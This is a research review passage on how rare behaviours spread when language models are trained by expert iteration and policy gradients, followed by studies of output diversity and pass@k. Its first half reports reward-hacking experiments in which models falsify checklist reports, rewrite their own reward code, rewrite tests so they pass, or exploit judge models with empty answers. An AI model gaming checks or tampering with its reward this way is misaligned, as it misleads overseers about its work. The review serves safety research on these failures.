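To test the selection model directly, researchers would plant a behavior in a language model at a known low rate, run several rounds of expert iteration, and measure the rate after each round. No published experiment appears to have done this. Researchers have used expert iteration on tasks that reward gaming, but the gaming was either common from the start or the only behavior the filter accepted. The growth curves that start from rare behaviors come from policy-gradient training.

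### Fifteen rounds on flawed questions

In 2024, AI safety researchers ran 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, using multiple-choice questions with deliberately flawed scoring. Some questions gave credit for agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Others displayed the points that a grader would supposedly give each option, and rewarded the option with the most points even if it was wrong. The model could reason in a scratchpad that did not affect its score. In each round, the researchers sampled five answers per question for 400 questions and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each.

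They then tested the model on four kinds of task it had never trained on. On average, it gamed them 2.6 times as often as before. The smallest increase, 1 percentage point, was on a task where an email assistant could hide from its user a complaint about the assistant's conduct. The largest, 19 points, was on a task where the model could choose code that merely returned the expected test results.

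Selection in these runs was strong. In the ideal model, picking the best of five answers raises a behavior from 0.1% to 96% of answers in five rounds if it always ranks first. But the filtered answers didn't include any from the four test tasks, so the increases on those tasks measure how much gaming carried over from other prompts, not how fast selection spread it on the training questions.

The model also reasoned more about the user's beliefs and about how the answer would be evaluated, according to GPT-4 Turbo's labels of sampled scratchpad text. This is some of the most direct evidence that expert iteration can strengthen reward-seeking. However, such reasoning was probably not rare to begin with, because the standard instructions described the scratchpad as hidden from a "preference model", and some questions included the grader's scores.

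Comparing the model before and after training also can't separate the effect of selection from the general effects of fine-tuning. In related experiments, the researchers trained models on honest, helpful answers, and gaming still increased in most settings. Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of the filter better. They sampled the model's own answers to opinion questions, then fine-tuned one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered answers. The first copy earned more of the flawed reward than the second on six of the eight kinds of task. The exceptions were the email and code tasks, which were the least like the opinion questions.

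### One round on each of several tasks

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks in which the gaming becomes steadily more serious. The first two tasks reward the model for agreeing with a user's views and for overrating a user's poems. The next two reward it for falsely reporting that a checklist is complete. In the last, the model can edit a copy of the code that computes its own reward. The researchers ran one round of expert iteration on each task in turn and found that training on sycophancy and the tasks after it could lead a model to tamper with its reward.

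In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the series with GPT-4o mini. For each of the first four tasks, the latest checkpoint generated answers, the filter kept only those that gamed the task, and fine-tuning continued from that checkpoint. They ran the series three times with different random seeds and measured most rates over 1,024 attempts each. The two checklist tasks require the same report, but the first includes a note that the user will double-check it.

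| Measurement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated poems, before any training | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Overrated poems, after the sycophancy round | 1.27% | 0.78% | 2.93% |
| Answers kept for the poetry round | 20 | 10 | 59 |
| False reports on the first checklist, after the poetry round | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Answers kept for the first checklist round | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 10 | 19 |
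| False reports on the second checklist, before and after that round | Run stopped | Run stopped | 1.07%, then 84.66% |

The first two runs stopped because McKee-Reid and colleagues required at least ten kept answers for fine-tuning. The rates of 0.10% and 0.20% correspond to one and two false reports in 1,024 attempts. At 0.20%, about 9,700 attempts yield 19 answers, while at 0.10% the same number would yield nine or ten, right at the cutoff. Whether the rare behavior spread at all therefore depended on a small difference in its rate, possibly due to chance.

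In the third run, fine-tuning on 19 examples multiplied the odds of a false report on the second checklist by about 500 in a single round. Ordinary expert iteration could hardly match this increase. The filter in this run accepted only gaming, so other answers had a pass rate of zero and the usual cap on a behavior's advantage did not apply. All 19 training examples also showed the behavior, whereas a rare behavior would appear in only a fraction of a percent of a typical kept set, and fine-tuning would also pull the model toward ordinary answers.

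McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that gaming would usually make up a small part of the training data. They point to a version of the series in which Denison and colleagues also rewarded helpful, honest answers and got qualitatively similar results. That version is closer to ordinary training, but it still used one round per task, so it cannot show whether gaming grows over repeated rounds.

The same experiments tested a way to find behaviors that ordinary sampling misses. McKee-Reid and colleagues let the model try a task up to five times in one conversation, showing it the reward after each failure and asking it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o mini never falsified the second checklist in 10,240 independent attempts, which puts the rate below about 0.03%. It falsified the checklist in about 2% of conversations when it had up to ten tries and reflected between them. More capable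 models reached rates of up to 97%.

When the researchers used reflection to collect training data, they kept only the successful attempt. The fine-tuned model then had to game new tasks on its first try, without reflection. In two of three such runs, the model later rewrote its own reward function in rare cases, which never happened in the standard runs. The third run stopped early after producing only five usable answers on the first checklist.

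With reflection, a behavior that a model almost never shows on its first attempt can still enter the kept set, which changes the starting point of the selection model. Zelikman and colleagues' hinted retries could have a similar effect.

### The nearest substitutes for a count after every round

Among experiments that repeat the loop many times, Roe and colleagues came closest to tracking a planted behavior, but they did not filter for success. Zhao and colleagues filtered for success, but they counted answer formats that were common from the start.

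Some evidence that self-training multiplies existing success rates comes from *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examined problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Two versions of self-training by rejection-sampling fine-tuning made 0 to 2 of these problems newly solvable in each run, compared with 8 to 11 for training on an outside teacher's answers. Multiplying all the original success rates by the same factor could explain the self-training results but not the results of training on the teacher's answers. On problems the original model had never solved, no self-trained model produced more than one correct answer in 128 attempts.

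This is what we would expect from selection without new variation. However, only nine problems provide informative evidence. The evidence also concerns the probability of a correct answer, and a habit that appears across many prompts may spread differently.

The missing experiment would not need a large model. Chaudhry's sample of 19,200 answers was big enough to distinguish a share of 0.1% from 0.2%. Sampling that many answers after every round, with a behavior of known pass rate, would give direct estimates of the advantage w and the transmission h.

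### Hidden words in stories

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) has the clearest growth curves for rare behaviors under policy-gradient training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, stories earned extra reward if they contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

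The table compares the measured times with predictions from ideal expert iteration, where the log-odds rise steadily, and from the GRPO equation for the case where only the behavior earns reward. Both predictions are scaled to match the most common of the five words.

| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to reach half | Average rise in log-odds per step | Steps if log-odds rose steadily | Steps under the GRPO equation |
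|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 26 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 | 29 | 88 |

Steady growth fits the two most common words almost exactly, but the rarer ones took much longer than it predicts. It predicts that "Tuesday" would reach half of the stories in about 29 steps, but the word was still just short of half after 100. Plain gradient ascent overestimates the time instead, predicting about 430 steps for "Tuesday" on the same scale. The GRPO equation comes closest overall, although it predicts growth that is too slow for the middle three words and too fast for the rarest.

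The starting shares are uncertain. They match counts of 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 stories containing each word out of 640, or five batches. A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 83.59% of stories, which matches a count of 535. If Prime Intellect measured the shares this way, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. But even from 0.004%, steady growth at the rate of the common words would have brought "Tuesday" to half of stories in about 45 steps, so measurement error in the starting share can't explain the delay on its own.

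Small batches explain part of the delay of more than 70 steps. At a share of 0.16%, a batch of 128 stories contains 0.2 examples on average, and about 82% of batches contain none, so the first example would take five or six steps to appear on average. The rest of the delay may come from the weak gradient that a policy-gradient method gets from a few examples. However, each word had only one reported run, and the words also differ in how easily they fit into a forest story.

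Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. The runs support this down to roughly one in a thousand, for a behavior as simple as adding a word. They don't support it for much rarer behaviors, which a run of 12,800 stories might never sample. They also don't support the company's claim that rare words follow the same exponential growth as common ones after a delay, because the average rise in log-odds per step for "Tuesday" was less than a third of that for "forgotten".

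Other words also became more or less common as the rewarded ones spread. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the model had moved to a different type of story, more adventure than fairy tale, in which a weekday fits better. "Copper" caused almost no such changes because it fits an ordinary forest story. In a similar process that biologists call hitchhiking, a gene variant spreads because it sits next to a favored one. Counting only one behavior can therefore miss other changes caused by the same selection.

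In further runs, Prime Intellect combined a hidden reward for the word "silver" with visible writing rules, such as avoiding commas. When the model had to follow every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" reached half of the answers in 38 steps. Reaching half took 77 steps when the model got partial credit for each of seven rules, which let it improve gradually, and 47 steps when it had one easy rule that it always followed. The word spread faster in the two runs where the model could gain little or no extra reward by writing better.

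A behavior that is already common can take over with very little data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO with a faulty checker and 320 answers over 20 rounds. The fraction of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%, while the model's true accuracy fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

### Traces of cheating in the training data

A model may pick up a rare behavior from another model's answers. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the model's solution, and a second file contains the test. The model can earn reward by solving the problem, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

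The researchers first had OpenAI's o4-mini generate about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't find a legitimate solution. Fine-tuning smaller models on this data was much like one round of expert iteration, except that a stronger model had generated the solutions.

After fine-tuning, the smaller models still almost never cheated. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. A filtered dataset can therefore pass on a behavior that is barely visible in the model trained on it, and later training can make that behavior dominant.

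Among other models trained on the same data, Llama-3.1-8B kept a cheating rate near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To see whether more examples would change this, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 answers in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and trained three small models on them. In all three, cheating spread later with the 5% dataset than with the others. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate eventually reached about 80% with every dataset, but Qwen2.5-3B's reached only about 19% with the 5% dataset and roughly half with the other two.

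The Llama result fits the selection model well, since a lower starting share delays the spread without changing where it ends. The Qwen result fits less well, because with a constant advantage and enough time, the 5% dose should have caught up with the others. Either the runs ended too early, or the models got better at the honest solution and cheating lost its advantage before it could spread. The *Physics of RL* post describes the second possibility for reward-seeking.

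The training data also influenced how models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on o4-mini's examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. Two models of different sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, but their different methods fit the idea that selection favors whichever successful variant a model already produces.

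### Planting several exploits at known rates

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran the closest available test of how starting share and pass rate combine. Their filter was a language model that judged whether answers to math problems were correct. These judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues picked 14 of these patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them.

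The patterns were extremely rare in the original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Only 19 of 174,760 answers, about one in 9,000, fell into any of the 14 groups. The researchers therefore introduced the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, depending on the run. They then trained the resulting models with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 answers each, using the judge's verdict as the only reward.

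To predict which pattern would spread first, the researchers multiplied each pattern's share p by its pass rate a. Multiplying this product by 256 gives what they call exposure, the number of accepted exploits of that kind expected in the first step. They counted a pattern as having spread once successful exploits of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row. A pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, the highest pass rate in six, and the highest starting share in two.

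In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner from the pass rate alone or the share alone, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs. In two of them, the winner started out less common than its rival, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

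Exposure also predicted the timing. Across the first patterns to spread in the 12 main runs, halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. The wait depended much less on rarity in Prime Intellect's runs, where a share 25 times lower took only about four times as long. The GRPO equation may explain the difference. Under it, waiting times grow like 1/p when ordinary answers also earn reward, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, but more slowly when almost nothing but the rare behavior does, as with the hidden words.

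In four of the two-pattern runs, the more common pattern spread first, although the judge accepted it less often than the other pattern. In three of these runs, the other pattern replaced it by step 300, a kind of reversal that the replicator equation predicts. In the fourth run, the other pattern disappeared from the model's answers before its higher acceptance rate could help it spread, and the first pattern stayed in the lead.

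Prompt difficulty mattered even more. All 12 runs in which a pattern spread used hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. No pattern spread in the runs on easy problems, which the model solved about 76% of the time, even when exposure was well above levels that were enough on hard problems. GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much weight on a hard problem as on an easy one, because it stands out more from the rest of its group. Expert iteration would produce a similar contrast, because w is also higher on hard problems.

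The runs also put a practical limit on the claim that no behavior is too rare to spread. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 accepted answers per step spread within 300 steps. Without planted patterns, total exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every exploit, and the control runs without them showed no spread. A much longer run might have given a different result, but training budgets are limited, and models can improve at the real task in the meantime.

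### Predicting when hacking takes over

Lyu and colleagues compared exploits that competed under the same training settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the settings affect the timing of hacking. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, with more than 19 million answers in total, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

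Most runs had the same loophole. The model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests would evaluate its solution, but it wasn't shown the function, so it could write its own version and pass automatically. In a smaller set of runs, the model could pass by memorizing the example results in the prompt.

The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach a hacking rate of 50%, and runs that differed only in random seed also varied. These results are consistent with the previous experiment, where exposure successfully ranked patterns within a run, under the same prompts and learning rate. Deng and colleagues instead compared different models and settings.

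Their simulator, also called SimHack, keeps three probabilities for each training prompt: that an answer is correct, a hack or neither. At every step it draws imaginary answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, with S_t for the probabilities and B_t for the answers drawn at step t, the update is

S_{t+1} ∝ α(B_t) · S_t + β(B_t),

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on which answers the model happened to sample, including answers to other prompts, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on another more likely.

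The actual calculation works with log-odds. If Δ_t is the change in a behavior's log-odds since the start of training, then, leaving out a smoothing term,

Δ_{t+1} = (1 + ηA_t) · Δ_t + ηb_t,

where η is the learning rate and A_t and b_t are the effects of the sampled batch. If A_t is zero and b_t is constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line, just as they do in ideal expert iteration. The additive term therefore does the work of multiplying the odds, while A_t strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. SimHack can thus be seen as a generalization of the simple selection model, with growth rates that vary between prompts and change from batch to batch.

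Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset for a model with 4 billion, under eight combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs with the target settings was off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs. For one of the eight combinations, both errors were exactly zero, probably because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached the threshold. Without that combination, the simulator's average error is about 13%.

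Generating more answers per prompt led to an earlier onset of hacking, as expected from finite sampling. Hacking also took over earlier when training began with easy problems than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest this happened because the hard problems were then grouped later in training, when few honest answers were left to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four orderings expected to delay hacking. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

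These results apply to settings where the simulator was trained on data from a smaller model with the same prompts and the same hack. Its estimates of how strongly each batch reinforces hacking come from runs in which hacking spread. It doesn't predict whether an unknown behavior will spread at all, which is a harder problem.

### Runs in which hacking barely spread

Some attempts to make hacking spread have had little success. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. It tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed because the tests were incomplete.

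EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In a separate test, it fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and measured how often they used 13 others. When not asked to hack, GPT-OSS-20b used the new exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 5%, although the two did equally well when asked to look for exploits.

The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues saw hacking become dominant in smaller Qwen3 models. Their main loophole was the same on all 992 problems, while EleutherAI's exploits differed between groups of problems. This difference also mattered in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. The number of prompts on which the same action succeeds may therefore matter as much to whether a rare behavior spreads as how often the model tries it at the start.

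## Evidence that repeated self-training narrows outputs and pass@k

In the ideal model, selection removes only failed answers. This raises the chance of a correct answer on the training problems, so pass@k never falls there, and the relative odds of any two correct answers stay the same. If a real model loses correct methods or stops solving some problems, the cause must be something the ideal model leaves out, such as small samples, shared parameters or an algorithm that favors common answers.

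Researchers have found such losses in many training runs, but not all. The results depend on the training method and on how researchers measure variety.

### What pass@k cannot measure

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that training can eliminate a solution method without changing pass@k, because pass@k on a single problem depends only on the probability of a correct answer. Suppose one model solves a geometry problem 30% of the time, always using coordinates. Another also solves it 30% of the time, but uses coordinates in half of its solutions and trigonometry in the other half. Both have a pass@10 of 97%. If training turned the second model into the first, the trigonometry solutions would disappear, but pass@k would stay the same for every k.

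Averaged over many problems, pass@k does show whether success is spread across them. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Its average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, while its average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%. A drop at large k is therefore evidence of lost coverage, where the model almost never solves some problems it used to solve occasionally. It isn't direct evidence that the solutions to any one problem have become less varied.

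Direct measures of variety also have weaknesses. Mistakes can raise the count of distinct answers. The share of correct solutions that are distinct tends to fall as a model gets more answers right, because each additional solution is more likely to repeat an earlier one.

### Several rounds of self-training

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, math and code. They first fine-tuned each model on existing solutions. In every later round, they sampled 50 answers per problem and fine-tuned the latest model on the correct ones. They also tried DPO and alternating between the two methods. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then leveled off or fell slightly. With only fine-tuning on correct answers, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to a peak of 68.9% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

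Mistral-7B's answers became less varied under all three methods. They contained fewer distinct word sequences, their meanings became more similar according to a separate language model, and a smaller proportion of their equations were distinct. Higher accuracy alone could explain the change in equations, but the narrowing seems to be real because variety also fell among incorrect answers. There should have been fewer incorrect answers as accuracy rose, but the comparison of meanings averages over pairs of answers, so it doesn't depend on their number in the same way.

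Wu and colleagues then took the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding but the first model did not. The first model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 random attempts. Later rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. This test covers only the problems the later model gained, so it doesn't measure how many the later model lost.

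Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) also measured coverage in *B-STaR*. They trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems, continuing from the last checkpoint each time. When the filter checked only the final answer, the proportion of distinct equations fell sharply. Pass@k rose at first, then fell back to about the level of a model fine-tuned on the original solutions.

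They also compared several versions of the loop. The table's last column gives the percentage of MATH problems for which 32 attempts included at least four distinct correct answers.

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | MATH, four distinct correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 36.6% | 88.5% | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| ReST-EM | 40.5% | 89.9% | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
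| Long rounds | 42.8% | 88.9% | 24.2% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Short rounds | 44.0% | 88.1% | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Short rounds, reasoning also scored | 46.8% | 91.4% | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 53.8% | 93.6% | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Only the version with short rounds and a simple filter clearly lost coverage on MATH. Even in that version, the model found several distinct correct answers to more problems than before, although the answers may have differed only in wording. On a set of coding problems, pass@32 rose slightly in every version. Self-training improved pass@1 in every case, but its effect on pass@32 was small, with both increases and decreases.

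Two changes helped preserve variety. One used a second model to score the reasoning and rejected correct answers with poor steps. The other was the B-STaR method. Between rounds, it adjusts the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are) and the strictness of the filter, choosing settings that yield enough distinct correct answers per problem. In the math runs, it raised the temperature from 0.5 to about 1.1.

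Singh and colleagues found no loss of coverage. After training with ReST-EM, the language model PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original at every k they plotted, although the gain was typically largest at k = 1. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each MATH problem gave 48.8% accuracy, up from 44.0% before training. Restarting from the base model each round and limiting the answers kept per problem may have helped preserve coverage, but Singh and colleagues ran only a few rounds and didn't test how either choice affects pass@k.

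Self-training can also keep improving the best of many attempts from round to round. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In every round, the model tried four times to shorten each of 145,000 proofs. The researchers kept the shortest valid result for each proof if it was at least 20% shorter than the original, fine-tuned the latest model on these examples, and started the next round from the shortened proofs.

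They did not measure pass@k, because a valid proof remains even when an attempt fails. The table instead gives the average reduction in proof length from a single attempt and from the best of 32 attempts, on two sets of test proofs.

| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
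| After round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| After round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| After round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Round 2, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Expert iteration improved all four results in every round. Reinforcement learning, starting from the round-2 model, did much better than a third round of expert iteration with one attempt, but worse with 32. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity under reinforcement learning. Compared with the round-2 model, however, the reinforcement-learning model's result with 32 attempts stayed level on miniF2F and fell only on PutnamBench, where the proofs are much longer than those it trained on.

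### Training on different approaches to a problem

Ordinary self-training may add little coverage because independent samples tend to repeat the model's most common approach. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) tested this in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* with one round of training on competitive programming, using problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

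In one of their methods, the model first lists several approaches to a problem and estimates the probability of each. It then writes a separate solution for each approach, following an instruction that doesn't appear in the training data. The table compares this method with ordinary sampling. The first test set, Cobalt, comes from the same source as the training problems, and the last two columns show averages over two other benchmarks.

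| Training answers | Cobalt pass@8 | Cobalt pass@64 | Other benchmarks pass@8 | Other benchmarks pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.6% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct ones from 4 ordinary samples | 4.9% | 19.8% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct ones from 64 ordinary samples | 6.3% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct ones from 4 listed approaches | 14.3% | 30.2% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect ones from 4 listed approaches | 12.5% | 29.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

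Ordinary self-training left pass@64 almost unchanged, while training on the listed approaches more than tripled pass@64 on the other benchmarks. In the last row, the model improved greatly after training only on failed answers, which is hard to explain by selection for correctness. It must have learned largely from the range of approaches in the data.

The choice of test problems probably exaggerates the gains somewhat. The original model nearly always fails each of them, so any model with different strengths would look better on them. But when Gurung and colleagues used the benchmarks' own difficulty ratings instead, they still found gains on medium and hard problems.

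These results also weaken the case, which *Phantom Gains* might suggest, that new abilities must come from an outside teacher. With a longer limit on answer length, approaches listed by the small model itself led to a pass@64 of 22.8% on the other benchmarks, compared with 13.4% for ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. A model can therefore draw on methods that it would rarely use without prompting and that seldom reach the filter in ordinary sampling.

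### Coverage under policy-gradient training

The best-known evidence of lost coverage comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained by policy gradients on math, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's. Within a single training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

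With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 of these problems on GSM8K, and to five of the six clear cases on AIME24, a set of competition problems. The samples are small, but they indicate that most of its successes came from valid reasoning.

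The researchers also found that the base model assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained model's solutions. This fits the selection model, but ideal filtering wouldn't explain why the trained model stopped solving other problems that the base model could solve.

Sampling could explain part of the difference. A trained model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so at the same temperature it explores less than the base model. Rath and colleagues report that Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

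Small benchmarks make individual comparisons unreliable. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, note that an AIME test has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three points. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can score up to 15 points apart. Yue and colleagues' finding is more convincing because it recurs across benchmarks, model families and six training algorithms.

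Prolonged reinforcement learning may partly expand the range of problems a model can solve. Gurung and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, as evidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher adds reasoning the model might never have sampled, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that selection alone adds little.

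Gurung and colleagues' runs show that policy-gradient training can also increase coverage without a teacher. It raised the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct's pass@64 from 21.9% to 29.3% on the hard Cobalt problems and from 5.2% to 11.4% on the other benchmarks. They used the method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which gives hard problems more weight, and chose checkpoints by their pass@8. But the same training lowered pass@64 on the other benchmarks from 17.5% to 16.0% for the model that had learned from listed approaches. The effect on coverage depends on the model's initial coverage as well as on the algorithm.

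### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a version in which the model answers a question several times and a checker identifies the correct answers. The copy, which acts as the teacher, receives one of these correct answers as a demonstration and computes its own probability for each token in the model's other answers. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's.

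Unlike a filter, the teacher can treat two correct answers differently. It tends to favor answers that resemble the demonstration, which most likely uses a common method. Correct answers that use common methods therefore get more support than correct answers that use rare ones.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a simplified case with a fixed teacher. Let I(y) be the average, over demonstrations, of ln[p(y | x, demonstration) / p(y | x)], which measures how much a demonstration raises the probability of answer y. If correct answer y is initially R times as likely as correct answer z, the ratio after optimal training is

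R · exp[(I(y) − I(z)) / (1+β)],

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose demonstrations typically double the probability of y and leave that of z unchanged. The ratio then doubles if there is no penalty, and rises by a factor of about 1.4 if β = 1. Under ideal filtering it would stay at R, by the rule about ties that Li and colleagues state.

The researchers tested this on a task where a model must find a path through a network of named objects, such as birds or flowers. Self-distilled models did well on networks like those in training but gained little from additional attempts. They used fewer kinds of path than models trained with GRPO, and mostly failed when the researchers blocked the routes to one of the two targets. Using more varied demonstrations from other models didn't solve the problem.

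On multiple-choice science questions, self-distillation gave higher average accuracy but lower pass@16:

| Model | GRPO pass@1 | Self-distillation pass@1 | GRPO pass@16 | Self-distillation pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.9% | 72.7% | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 62.0% | 69.1% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

However, pass@16 is a weak measure of ability on such questions. If there are four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Some of GRPO's lead may come from the GRPO-trained model changing its answer more often. The path task is better evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess a valid path.

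Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, can be a misleading measure of output diversity. On the science questions, self-distilled models had higher token entropy than GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the path task, adding a reward to GRPO for using different kinds of path made the model's answers more varied but left token entropy about the same.

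### When fine-tuning increases variety

Rath and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and their result seems to contradict the usual account. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used 1,500 GSM8K problems that the model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For rejection sampling, they sampled eight answers per problem and kept only the shortest correct one. They made a single pass through the problems with each method, so the experiment didn't test repeated rounds of expert iteration.

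The first three rows of the table give changes from the start of training, and the rest give final scores, all averaged over three runs.

| Measurement on GSM8K | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Entropy of final answers | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Pass@1 | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.0% | 91.4% |
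| Pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.9% |

All three measures of variety rose in every fine-tuning run and fell in every GRPO run. Yet pass@8 and pass@32 were nearly the same for both methods, though the experiment could have missed differences of two or three percentage points.

The increase in distinct answers after fine-tuning may partly reflect lower accuracy rather than greater diversity. Fine-tuning slightly lowered pass@1 in every run, and when a problem has only one correct answer, more mistakes can produce more distinct answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem, GRPO's wrong answers were only 2% to 3% less varied. They conclude that most of the difference in distinct answers came from differences in accuracy.

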